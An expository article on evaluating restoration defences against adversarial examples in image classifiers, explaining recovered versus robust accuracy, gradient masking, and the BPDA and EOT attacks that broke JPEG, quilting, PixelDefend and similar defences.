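# Evaluating restoration defences against adversarial examples: adaptive attacks, gradient masking and overstated robustness

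## What a restoration defence is and what its accuracy figures measure

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier, which assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, picks a wrong one. Researchers have studied the effect since 2013 and have also produced it in speech, text and malware classifiers, but nobody has found a complete remedy.

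A restoration defence is a step applied before the classifier that is meant to remove the attacker's changes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write the classifier as f and the cleaning step as g, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). They assume g(x) ≈ x, meaning that cleaning changes an input only slightly. Such defences are appealing because the classifier needs no retraining and one g can serve many classifiers. Establishing whether g makes the system any safer is harder than it looks, because the easiest accuracy figure to obtain comes from attacks that ignore g.

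### Budgets, and how an attacker spends them

An attack needs a limit, because otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. This limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under a stated measure. For images, the usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value.

A digital colour image stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each number by at most 8 in either direction, independently of the others, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Athalye and colleagues rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 0.031, while Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, keep the 0–255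 scale and write 8.

Such small changes are enough because the attacker can make many of them at once. If a model's score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the attacker could change every value by ε in its harmful direction and shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under changes this small, neural networks often behave enough like weighted sums for the same method to work.

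The budget also has to be small enough that the perturbation does not change the correct answer. At 8/255 this is hardly in doubt. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) attacked product photos on web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. They also allowed a plainly visible 64/255, and had two annotators confirm that people could still recognise the products. Real attackers need not keep to either limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that budgets of this type match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a system that fails under such a narrow restriction will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

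The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in one line, here with the model's weights left out of the notation:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The loss L grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and sgn keeps only the plus or minus sign. The attacker takes a step of size α in that direction. S is the set of permitted perturbations, and the projection Π moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the limit before the attacker repeats the process.

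Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with much higher loss that PGD misses. The conjecture also depends on the gradient being informative. A cleaning step can make the gradient uninformative, so that PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

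The same paper also used PGD for defence, in a method called adversarial training. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. This method is the main alternative to restoration, and the two are often combined.

### How a restoration step works

The simplest cleaning steps compress the image. JPEG splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values themselves, such as from 256 levels to 8. If the attacker's change is smaller than the rounding step, rounding may remove it. But if a value lies near a rounding boundary, the change may make it round to the wrong level, which enlarges the change.

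Filters smooth the picture instead of rounding. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with those neighbours that resemble it. According to *Fragile by Design* (2025), this removes fine-grained noise while keeping the picture's important structures. Blur and added random noise are related methods. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried both on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A wide blur in front of their convolutional network cut the error on attacked digits from 100% to 43.8% but raised the error on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. For a simpler network, the same blur raised the clean error from 1.6% to 14.8%. Any g that discards information lowers clean accuracy, which is the defended system's accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked.

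A denoising network learns from examples how to clean an input. Gu and Rigazio used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. They trained it to turn attacked digits back into the originals and to reproduce clean digits unchanged. This worked far better than blur, reducing the error on attacked digits from about 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the attacked digits were made using a different classifier from the one used for the training examples.

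Generative purification, the most extensive form of restoration, uses a model that has learned what natural images look like to rebuild the input as one of them. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) traces the development of these models from generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders to energy-based and diffusion models. A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to the input to obscure the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise step by step. More noise obscures more of the attack but also more of the picture, so the noise level is a compromise.

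Much of this work assumes that natural images occupy a thin region in the space of all possible pixel arrays, that adversarial examples lie just outside it, and that cleaning moves them back in. This explains why cleaning often works on old attacks, but it leaves out the classifier. f may still mislabel an image that looks entirely natural to a person or scores as natural under a generative model, and an attacker who can influence the output of g can search for such an image. Gu and Rigazio similarly suspected that their autoencoder had more blind spots with respect to the classification task because they had trained it without regard to that task.

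### Recovered accuracy and robust accuracy

Most of the defences above earned their first good results in the same way. The researcher attacks the classifier f alone, stores the adversarial examples, passes them through g and counts how many f now labels correctly. Write δ_f(x) for the perturbation that the attack on f produces for the input x. The recovered accuracy of the system is then

$$A_{\text{rec}} = \Pr\left[\,f(g(x+\delta_f(x))) = y\,\right],$$

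where the probability runs over test inputs x with correct labels y. Robust accuracy asks for much more:

$$A_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\left[\,f(g(x+\delta)) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S\,\right].$$

An input counts towards robust accuracy only if no permitted perturbation whatever leads the whole system astray. (Both formulas take g to be deterministic; a g that draws random numbers needs further choices.)

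Recovered accuracy is always at least as high as robust accuracy at the same budget and on the same test inputs. If an input counts towards robust accuracy, the system labels it correctly under every perturbation in S, including δ_f(x), so it also counts towards recovered accuracy. The converse fails because δ_f(x) is only one point in S, and it was chosen to cause errors in f alone, without regard to g.

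The set S is too large to search exhaustively. With whole-number pixel values and a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take 17 settings, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidate images. An attack examines a tiny fraction of them and returns one. By the argument of the last paragraph, accuracy under any attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A better attack can lower the figure, but no attack can show that the true value is as high as the measured one. Only a mathematical proof can guarantee a lower bound.

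Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true worst-case risk and the risk measured using that attack. A high score alone does not show whether a model is robust or merely obscure to the attack. In their tests, a classifier with a learned denoiser kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against adversarial examples made for the classifier alone with a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together at the same budget, accuracy was 0%.

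Researchers can tighten the bound by running several different attacks and counting an input as correct only if it survives them all. Agreement between different kinds of attack is some evidence that the bound is close. Uesato and colleagues tried this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had scored 47% under PGD at a budget of 8. They added SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient and instead estimates a useful direction from how the output changes when the input is randomly perturbed. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. They called this evidence "far from conclusive", rightly, because two attacks can share a weakness, but it is much better evidence than the failure of a single attack.

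### A defence small enough to work by hand

Suppose an input has two features, x = (0.5, 0.3). The classifier f computes the score 3x₁ − x₂ and outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. The clean score is 1.2, so f correctly outputs "positive". The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5. The defence g replaces both features with their mean.

An attacker who looks only at f lowers x₁, which has a positive weight, and raises x₂, which has a negative one. The best perturbation is (−0.5, +0.5), which lowers the bare classifier's score to −0.8. The restoration step completely removes the effect of this perturbation, because lowering one feature and raising the other by the same amount doesn't change their mean. An attacker who looks at f and g together takes the averaging into account. After averaging, the score is three times the mean minus the mean, or twice the mean, which is x₁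 + x₂. Both features now have positive weights, so the best perturbation lowers both.

| Perturbation | Attacked input | Score of f alone | Input after g | Score of f after g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| (−0.5, +0.5), built against f | (0.0, 0.8) | −0.8 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| (−0.5, −0.5), built against f and g | (0.0, −0.2) | 0.2 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.2 |

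On this one input, the recovered accuracy is 100% and the robust accuracy is 0% at the same budget. Raising the budget would not expose the problem if the attacker still ignored g. A perturbation of (−5, +5) also leaves the mean at 0.4, so the defence would appear to withstand changes ten times as large.

The averaging does add some robustness. With a budget of ε per feature, the bare classifier's worst score is 1.2 − 4ε, which drops below zero once ε exceeds 0.3. The defended system's worst score is 0.8 − 2ε, which drops below zero once ε exceeds 0.4. So g protects this input against budgets between 0.3 and 0.4, a modest gain that the recovered accuracy does not show.

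A restoration defence can make a real network less robust. When Gu and Rigazio attacked an autoencoder and classifier as one network, they needed smaller changes than against the classifier alone. For their convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect with a stronger classifier. Its adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had 44.1% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Putting any of three published denoisers in front of the model lowered this to between 16.4% and 18.5% when the attacks ran through the denoiser too. The paper's own denoiser, trained on examples made against the full system, brought accuracy back to 43.3%, about the same as the classifier without a denoiser.

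In the last row of the table, the perturbation that defeats the defended system leaves the bare classifier with a score of 0.2, which is still correct. This too has a counterpart in practice. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), a study of systems that check a speaker's identity by voice, reports a test in which the developers of a diffusion-based purifier attacked the purifier and verifier together and then removed the purifier.

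 The same examples then no longer fooled the verifier. A stored set of adversarial examples tests only the system against which someone built it.

### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker finds (−0.5, +0.5) or (−0.5, −0.5) depends on what the attacker knows, so a robustness figure means little without a description of that knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks.

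An oblivious attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. Recovered accuracy is measured against this attacker, which Lin and colleagues call "grey-box" and Carlini and colleagues call "zero-knowledge". Such labels can be misleading. Uesato and colleagues point out that the original paper on the learned denoiser called a test "white-box" although it used examples made for the undefended network.

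An attacker with partial knowledge may, for example, know that a purifier is present but not which one, and may develop the attack on a stand-in. In the two-feature example, an attacker who wrongly believes that g computes the weighted mean 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ still lowers both features, and so finds exactly the perturbation that defeats the real g. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same effect in diffusion purifiers. Examples optimised through one stand-in purifier, with a budget of 4/255, also worked against other purifiers that held up well against ordinary PGD.

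A white-box attacker has the classifier, its weights and the defence. Athalye and colleagues withhold only the random numbers that a defence draws when it runs. Even with full access, an attack can be weak, because an evaluator who runs PGD with its usual settings may get a useless gradient and record a high accuracy. To design an adaptive attack, an evaluator studies the completed defence, works out what about this particular g would make ordinary attacks fail, and finds a way round it. For instance, if g has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation of g when computing the gradient, and if g is random, the attacker can average over many runs.

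Security researchers assume that attackers know the defence, because designs leak. Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure when everything about it except a small key is public. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". They consider a secret legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated afresh for each run meet both conditions, whereas a company's use of JPEG before its classifier meets neither.

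Strong attacks are also useful for testing reliability when there is no attacker. A system that fails once in a billion cases has about a 99.9% chance of passing all of a million random tests. An attack that deliberately searches for the failure is far more likely to find it, and hiding g from the tester makes no sense for this purpose.

### Where secrecy may be realistic

Some deployments do limit what attackers can learn about the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that this is true of network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for break-ins. According to the paper, outsiders have no access to the model's gradients, operators do not build these systems to take outsiders' queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another so tightly that an attacker cannot vary them freely. It also cites earlier work that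 found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. On this view, a resource-intensive defence against white-box attacks adds little protection.

An unknown cleaning step can also hinder attackers who can only query the model. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) reports that a single preprocessor, such as resizing, made leading query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. This protection depends on the attacker not knowing the preprocessor, however, and a poster on the same work (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) describes how to use queries to identify which preprocessors a service uses. Attacks that then take those preprocessors into account do better than attacks that ignore them.

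The most detailed case comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025). It studied Magika, a model that Gmail uses to recognise the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika with the same weights that Gmail used, so outsiders had white-box access to a production system. The researchers could make Magika mistake a file's type in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes.

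Nasr and colleagues then tried keeping secret which stretches of the file the model reads. Attackers who trained many substitute models with different guesses still succeeded more than 90% of the time, and sending probe files to narrow down the guesses reduced the work required. Using a secret key to scramble the bytes that the model reads, with a single round of the AES cipher before classification, worked better. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google put the scheme into production. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still succeed by obtaining the model and the key, or by making enough direct queries.

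This keyed step scrambles its input and restores nothing, and the authors doubt that it would work on tasks with subtler patterns than file types. But the Gmail case shows what a serious argument from secrecy requires. The attacker in the test knew the algorithm, had similar training data and lacked only the key and the private model. An oblivious attacker, who does not know that g exists, is much weaker. A restoration defence that anyone can download also has no key to keep secret.

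## JPEG compression, total variation and image quilting: the 2018 break of input transformations

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed a restoration defence with no secret key. They published their code and argued that even an attacker who knew the cleaning step would struggle, because the step had no usable gradient and made random choices. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues overcame both obstacles and reduced the defence's accuracy from over 60% to zero. Evaluators still use the two main techniques from that attack.

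### Five ways to clean a photograph

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels. Cropping and rescaling cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture, enlarges each one to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. This moves the perturbation away from the positions the attacker designed it for. They used eight levels for bit-depth reduction and quality 75 out of 100 for JPEG compression.

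JPEG rounds fine patterns coarsely, because people barely notice them, and broad patterns more precisely, which weakens it as a defence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Distillation*, found that adversarial perturbations are spread almost evenly over all 64 wave patterns in a JPEG block, so much of the attack survives the finer rounding of the broad patterns. They also calculated that changing each pixel by up to ε can shift the strength of one pattern by up to 8ε. JPEG is only certain to remove such a shift if its rounding step is above 16ε, which is 128 when ε is 8 on the 0–255 scale. In their test, lowering the quality from 100 to 50 damaged the pictures enough to reduce clean accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and a simple one-step attack still succeeded 62% of the time.

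Total variation minimisation throws away a random half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image that agrees with the rest. If m is 1 for each value kept and 0 for each value dropped, the rebuilt image z solves

$$\min_{z}\; \lVert m \odot (z - x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z).$$

The first term penalises differences from the kept values. The total variation, TV(z), sums the differences between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns, and λ, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.03, controls the weight on smoothness.

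A row of four pixels with values 100, 100, 200, 200 crosses the edge of an object and has a total variation of 100. An attacker who changes each value by 8 can turn the row into 108, 92, 208, 192, which raises the total variation to 16 + 116 + 16 = 148. Flattening these ripples lowers the total variation by 48 and moves each pixel by only 8. Flattening the edge as well would lower it by another 100, but would move each pixel by about 50, far from the values that the method kept. With a suitable λ, the method therefore removes the ripples without flattening the edge.

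Image quilting replaces every pixel of the input with pixels from images the attacker never touched. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from ImageNet photographs. For each position on a grid, the method finds the patches that most resemble the input there and pastes in one of them, which some experiments chose at random from the ten nearest. The patches overlap, and an algorithm cuts them along the least visible seam. The attacker still influences which patches the method selects, and having a million to choose from at every grid position leaves a lot of room to steer the result.

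### The original results

Guo and colleagues measured attack size by normalised ℓ2 dissimilarity, which is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, both taken as vectors of pixel values. They used four established attacks and found that the transformations worked much better when they retrained the classifier on transformed images. With quilting and a retrained network, accuracy was between 64% and 66% at a dissimilarity of 0.06, compared with 70% on clean images.

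Those attacks, however, targeted an ordinary network that had not been trained on quilted images. When Guo and colleagues attacked the retrained networks, still without the transformation, accuracy fell to between 31% and 50% for cropping, total variation and quilting. Athalye and colleagues report that at the smallest budget, a dissimilarity of 0.01, the strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. All of these figures are recovered accuracies, since none of the attacks accounted for the transformation.

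Guo and colleagues claimed more than they tested. They criticised other defences for violating Kerckhoffs' principle, and wrote that a complex, non-differentiable and random g makes an attack difficult "even when the adversary knows both" the classifier and g. But they left attacks designed specifically against their transformations to future work. They expected a median filter to be a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it, and preferred total variation and quilting because an attacker can't easily do so. They also argued that randomness would help, since one perturbation would have to work for the whole range of images that g might produce.

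### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye and colleagues coined the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and they distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients. In some earlier defences, the masking instead arose in training, when a network learned weights whose gradients pointed the wrong way.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. For example, rounding pixel values to eight levels puts the levels about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale, so 50 and 51 both become 36. Because the output doesn't change, the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction in which to move. At the few points where the output jumps to the next level, the derivative doesn't exist. Quilting has the same problem, because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change which patch is selected. Numerical errors can also shatter a gradient, and so can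 smooth operations if following their gradient doesn't lead to a higher loss.

Randomised defences produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed for one random crop is correct for that crop, but the classifier will receive a different crop when the attack runs.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a cleaning step that runs a neural network repeatedly. The chain rule multiplies one factor for every step. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000. None of the five transformations depends on this effect, but it arises in PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two defences built on generative models. The general remedy is reparameterisation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker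 can then search over z using gradients of f(h(z)), without differentiating through g.

### BPDA: the real defence forwards, a stand-in backwards

Athalye and colleagues dealt with shattered gradients by a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. By the chain rule, the gradient that an attacker needs is a product:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

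The second factor is the classifier's own gradient, which causes no trouble. The first, J_g, records how each output value of g responds to each input value, and for rounding it is zero almost everywhere. BPDA replaces only this factor. In the simplest version, the attacker

1. runs the current attacked image x̂ through the real g, and the result g(x̂) through f;
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input at g(x̂);
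3. treats g as the identity function, whose derivative is 1, and so uses that gradient unchanged as the gradient for x̂;
4. takes a PGD step on x̂ and starts again.

The justification is that a cleaning step g has to satisfy g(x) ≈ x, or the classifier would no longer recognise the picture. Two functions can have similar values but quite different derivatives, as with a ramp and a staircase with flat steps that follows it. But g can stay close to x over a wide range only if its output rises with its input, so its average slope is about 1.

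In the rounding example, raising a pixel from 50 to 54 has no effect, while raising it from 54 to 55 lifts the output from 36 to 73. The identity function's slope is too steep for the first change and far too shallow for the second. Over thousands of pixels and many iterations, these errors cancel out well enough. Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, and ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 iterations.

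The attacker has to use the real g in the forward pass to get the classifier's gradient at the image the classifier will receive. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

If g changes the form of its input, the attacker can't approximate it with the identity and needs another smooth function. Thermometer encoding, another 2018 defence, writes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced its abrupt switches from 0 to 1 with gradual ramps. The attack in the original paper had reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 50% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, while BPDA reduced it to 1% at half that budget.

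A bad stand-in can make a weak defence look strong. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT, a defence that applies a random sequence of image transformations. BaRT's developers had tested it with BPDA, using small neural networks that they trained to imitate each transformation. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, Sitawarin and colleagues measured the following accuracies:

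| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| no attack | 88% |
| small networks trained as stand-ins | 52% |
| identity function | 36% |
| exact gradient where one exists, trained stand-in elsewhere | 25% |

The trained stand-ins did worse than no training. One likely reason is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate a crop, which moves parts of the picture much further. The original, optimistic result has nonetheless persisted, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) still counted BaRT among the best defences available.

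### EOT: averaging over the random choices

Against random defences, Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. Suppose that the defence applies one of n transformations t₁, …, tₙ, and chooses tᵢ with probability pᵢ. The attacker can't know which one will come up, and so tries to raise the average loss:

$$\bar L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, and the probabilities don't depend on x, so

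$$\nabla \bar L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

The gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. For a continuous range of random choices, such as rotation by any angle, the sum becomes an integral, and the result still holds if the functions are smooth enough. In practice, the attacker draws a few new transformations at each step and averages the resulting gradients.

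Averaging matters because PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient. Raising a pixel might increase the loss by 3 under half of the draws and reduce it by 1 under the other half. An attacker who uses one draw per step will raise the pixel about as often as lower it, and so make little progress on it. The average change is +1, so an attacker who averages over many draws will correctly raise the pixel.

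In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had developed EOT for a different purpose, to make adversarial examples that keep working when photographed from new angles or in different light. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern on its shell, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

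Guo and colleagues were right that randomness makes a classifier harder to fool, because the attack must work across a range of images rather than on a single one. The EOT experiments also showed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, but the perturbations needed were still small.

An EOT attack can also overstate a defence's robustness if it is poorly designed. Sitawarin and colleagues built a random defence using only differentiable transformations and tuned it to be as robust as possible. A standard EOT attack left it with 71% accuracy. An attack with a different loss function and a better optimiser, both chosen to handle noisy gradients, reduced accuracy to 6%.

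### The re-test

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the reported accuracy of over 60% on their own InceptionV3 classifier. They then attacked each transformation with a technique chosen for the way it obstructed gradient-based attacks.

| Transformation | Obstacle for the attacker | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | random choices | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | rounding | BPDA with the identity |
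| JPEG compression | rounding | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variation minimisation | random choices and no usable gradient | EOT and BPDA |
| Image quilting | random choices and no usable gradient | EOT and BPDA |

The attacker combines the two techniques by running the real transformation several times with new random choices, taking the classifier's gradient at each result, as in BPDA, and averaging the gradients.

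Athalye and colleagues chose a random wrong label for each of 1,000 images and tried to make the classifier output exactly that label, which is harder than causing any error. They succeeded every time, and accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest defence at the smallest budget in the original paper, a dissimilarity of 0.01. Their text equates this budget with a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel value, but their summary table gives 0.005. The budget is 1% of the image's root-mean-square pixel value, which can't exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so only the smaller number can be right. A change of 0.005 is little more than one level on the 0–255 scale.

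The re-test left two gaps. Guo and colleagues had also combined the transformations, but Athalye and colleagues attacked them only one at a time. They justified this by citing earlier work in which combinations of weak defences were usually not much stronger than their best component. It was reasonable to expect the same here, but they didn't test it. After corresponding with Guo and colleagues, they also acknowledged that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

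Later tests of JPEG support the main result. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, attacked a JPEG-protected ResNet-50 on ImageNet, reducing its accuracy to 5.2% at 4/255 and 0.24% at 8/255. For the compression methods they tested, the strongest attacks used either a gradient through the compression itself, with JPEG's rounding smoothed out, or a larger network trained to imitate the compression, rather than the identity function as a stand-in.

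JPEG compression has kept some of its benefit against adaptive attacks in some tests. Liu and colleagues redesigned JPEG's rounding steps to suit neural networks instead of human eyes, and reported about 60% accuracy under BPDA, with a loss of about one percentage point on clean images. They did not consider it immune. *DRIFT* (2026) tested JPEG at quality 50 in front of a model that controls a simulated robot, where the attacker adds an adversarial patch to what the robot sees. The patch made 2% of otherwise successful tasks fail when the attacker ignored JPEG, and 28.7% when the attack included it. The second attack was still considerably weaker than the same attack without JPEG.

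### Seven defences out of nine

Guo and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues counted 13 defence papers accepted there that year and examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The six retained accuracies between 0% and 9%, mostly on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

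The seven included random resizing of the input and stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The original test of the pruning method used a single step along the gradient. Athalye and colleagues took many steps, averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each, and reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0%.

Another of the seven, a statistical measure for detecting adversarial examples, had not been proposed as a defence. It failed even against an oblivious attacker. Athalye and colleagues built adversarial examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, and the detector classified 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of ordinary images.

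The two defences that held up both use forms of adversarial training, without a cleaning step. One kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 and the other 15% at 0.015, close to the figures originally reported. Adding an obfuscating step to adversarial training could even make a network less robust. A thermometer-encoded network with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

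The tally deserves trust because Athalye and colleagues reproduced each original result before attacking it, showed their findings to the defence's authors and published their code. They noted that most of the papers devoted about half their length to evaluation, so they didn't blame the failures on carelessness. But the evaluations showed that the defences resisted existing attacks, when they should have been serious attempts to break them.

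### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest an attack has failed because of masked gradients. They warned that the list might not cover every case, and later researchers have criticised it, but an evaluator can check each one with a simple comparison.

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a poor local optimum.
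- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and has the gradient as well. If attacks that do without the defended model's gradient work better, that gradient is probably misleading. The thermometer-encoding paper contained this sign. Its adversarially trained network scored 80% under the white-box attack but only 67% against examples made on another model.
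- An attack with no budget limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. No classifier can have any robustness left once the attacker may swap in a different picture. The authors of the detection measure had tried an unlimited attack on their own detector, and its success rate was 0%.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget is a very inefficient search, and a working gradient should beat it easily.
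- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, and a much larger budget should make the attack much more successful. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the accuracy of quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew. They presented this as a strength of quilting, but their attacks ignored the cleaning step, just like the (−5, +5) perturbation in the two-feature example.

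## PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and learned denoisers: moving inputs back towards natural images

Image quilting rebuilds a picture from patches of clean photographs, but it has no model of what a whole photograph looks like. In 2017 several research groups added such a model by training neural networks on natural images. They used these networks to move each input back towards the kind of picture the classifier was trained on.

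### The off-manifold argument

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) started from the common assumption that adversarial examples lie outside the manifold, the thin region that natural images occupy. A classifier learns only from points on the manifold, so it may generalise badly to inputs just off it. A digit classifier also has to name a digit when an input is far from the manifold, even if the picture contains none. Meng and Chen therefore proposed rejecting distant inputs and moving nearby ones back towards the manifold.

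Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *PixelDefend* by training a PixelCNN, a generative model that assigns every image a probability, on clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarial examples from several attacks had clearly lower probabilities than clean images, although the PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Song and colleagues concluded that classifiers fail on these images mainly because they never trained on anything like them.

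Their own results complicate this explanation, because they show that low probability alone doesn't make a classifier fail. Random noise of up to 8 levels per pixel value also made the images improbable, yet an ordinary network still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly. An iterative attack with the same limit reduced its accuracy to 0%.

### Four ways back

MagNet uses autoencoders trained only on clean images. These networks poorly reconstruct images unlike their training data, so one detector rejects any input that differs too much from its reconstruction. Another compares the classifier's outputs on the input and the reconstruction. If the input passes, the classifier receives the reconstruction.

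Meng and Chen did not claim that this would stop a white-box attacker. When they gave the attacker the autoencoder's weights, every adversarial example got through the reconstruction step. They aimed to stop a grey-box attacker, who knows everything about the defence except its weights. They trained several dissimilar autoencoders and picked one at random when the system ran, much as a cipher depends on a random key. This raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 80%.

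PixelDefend looks for the most probable image near the input x:

$$\max_{x^*}\; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^* - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

An exact search is infeasible, so PixelDefend searches greedily. It uses a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the values before it, to choose the most likely value within the permitted range, one value at a time. With ε_defend = 16, a value of 128 can become anything from 112 to 144. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier whose inputs were first processed by PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy at 8/255 under the strongest attack in the main tests, which targeted only the classifier. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%.

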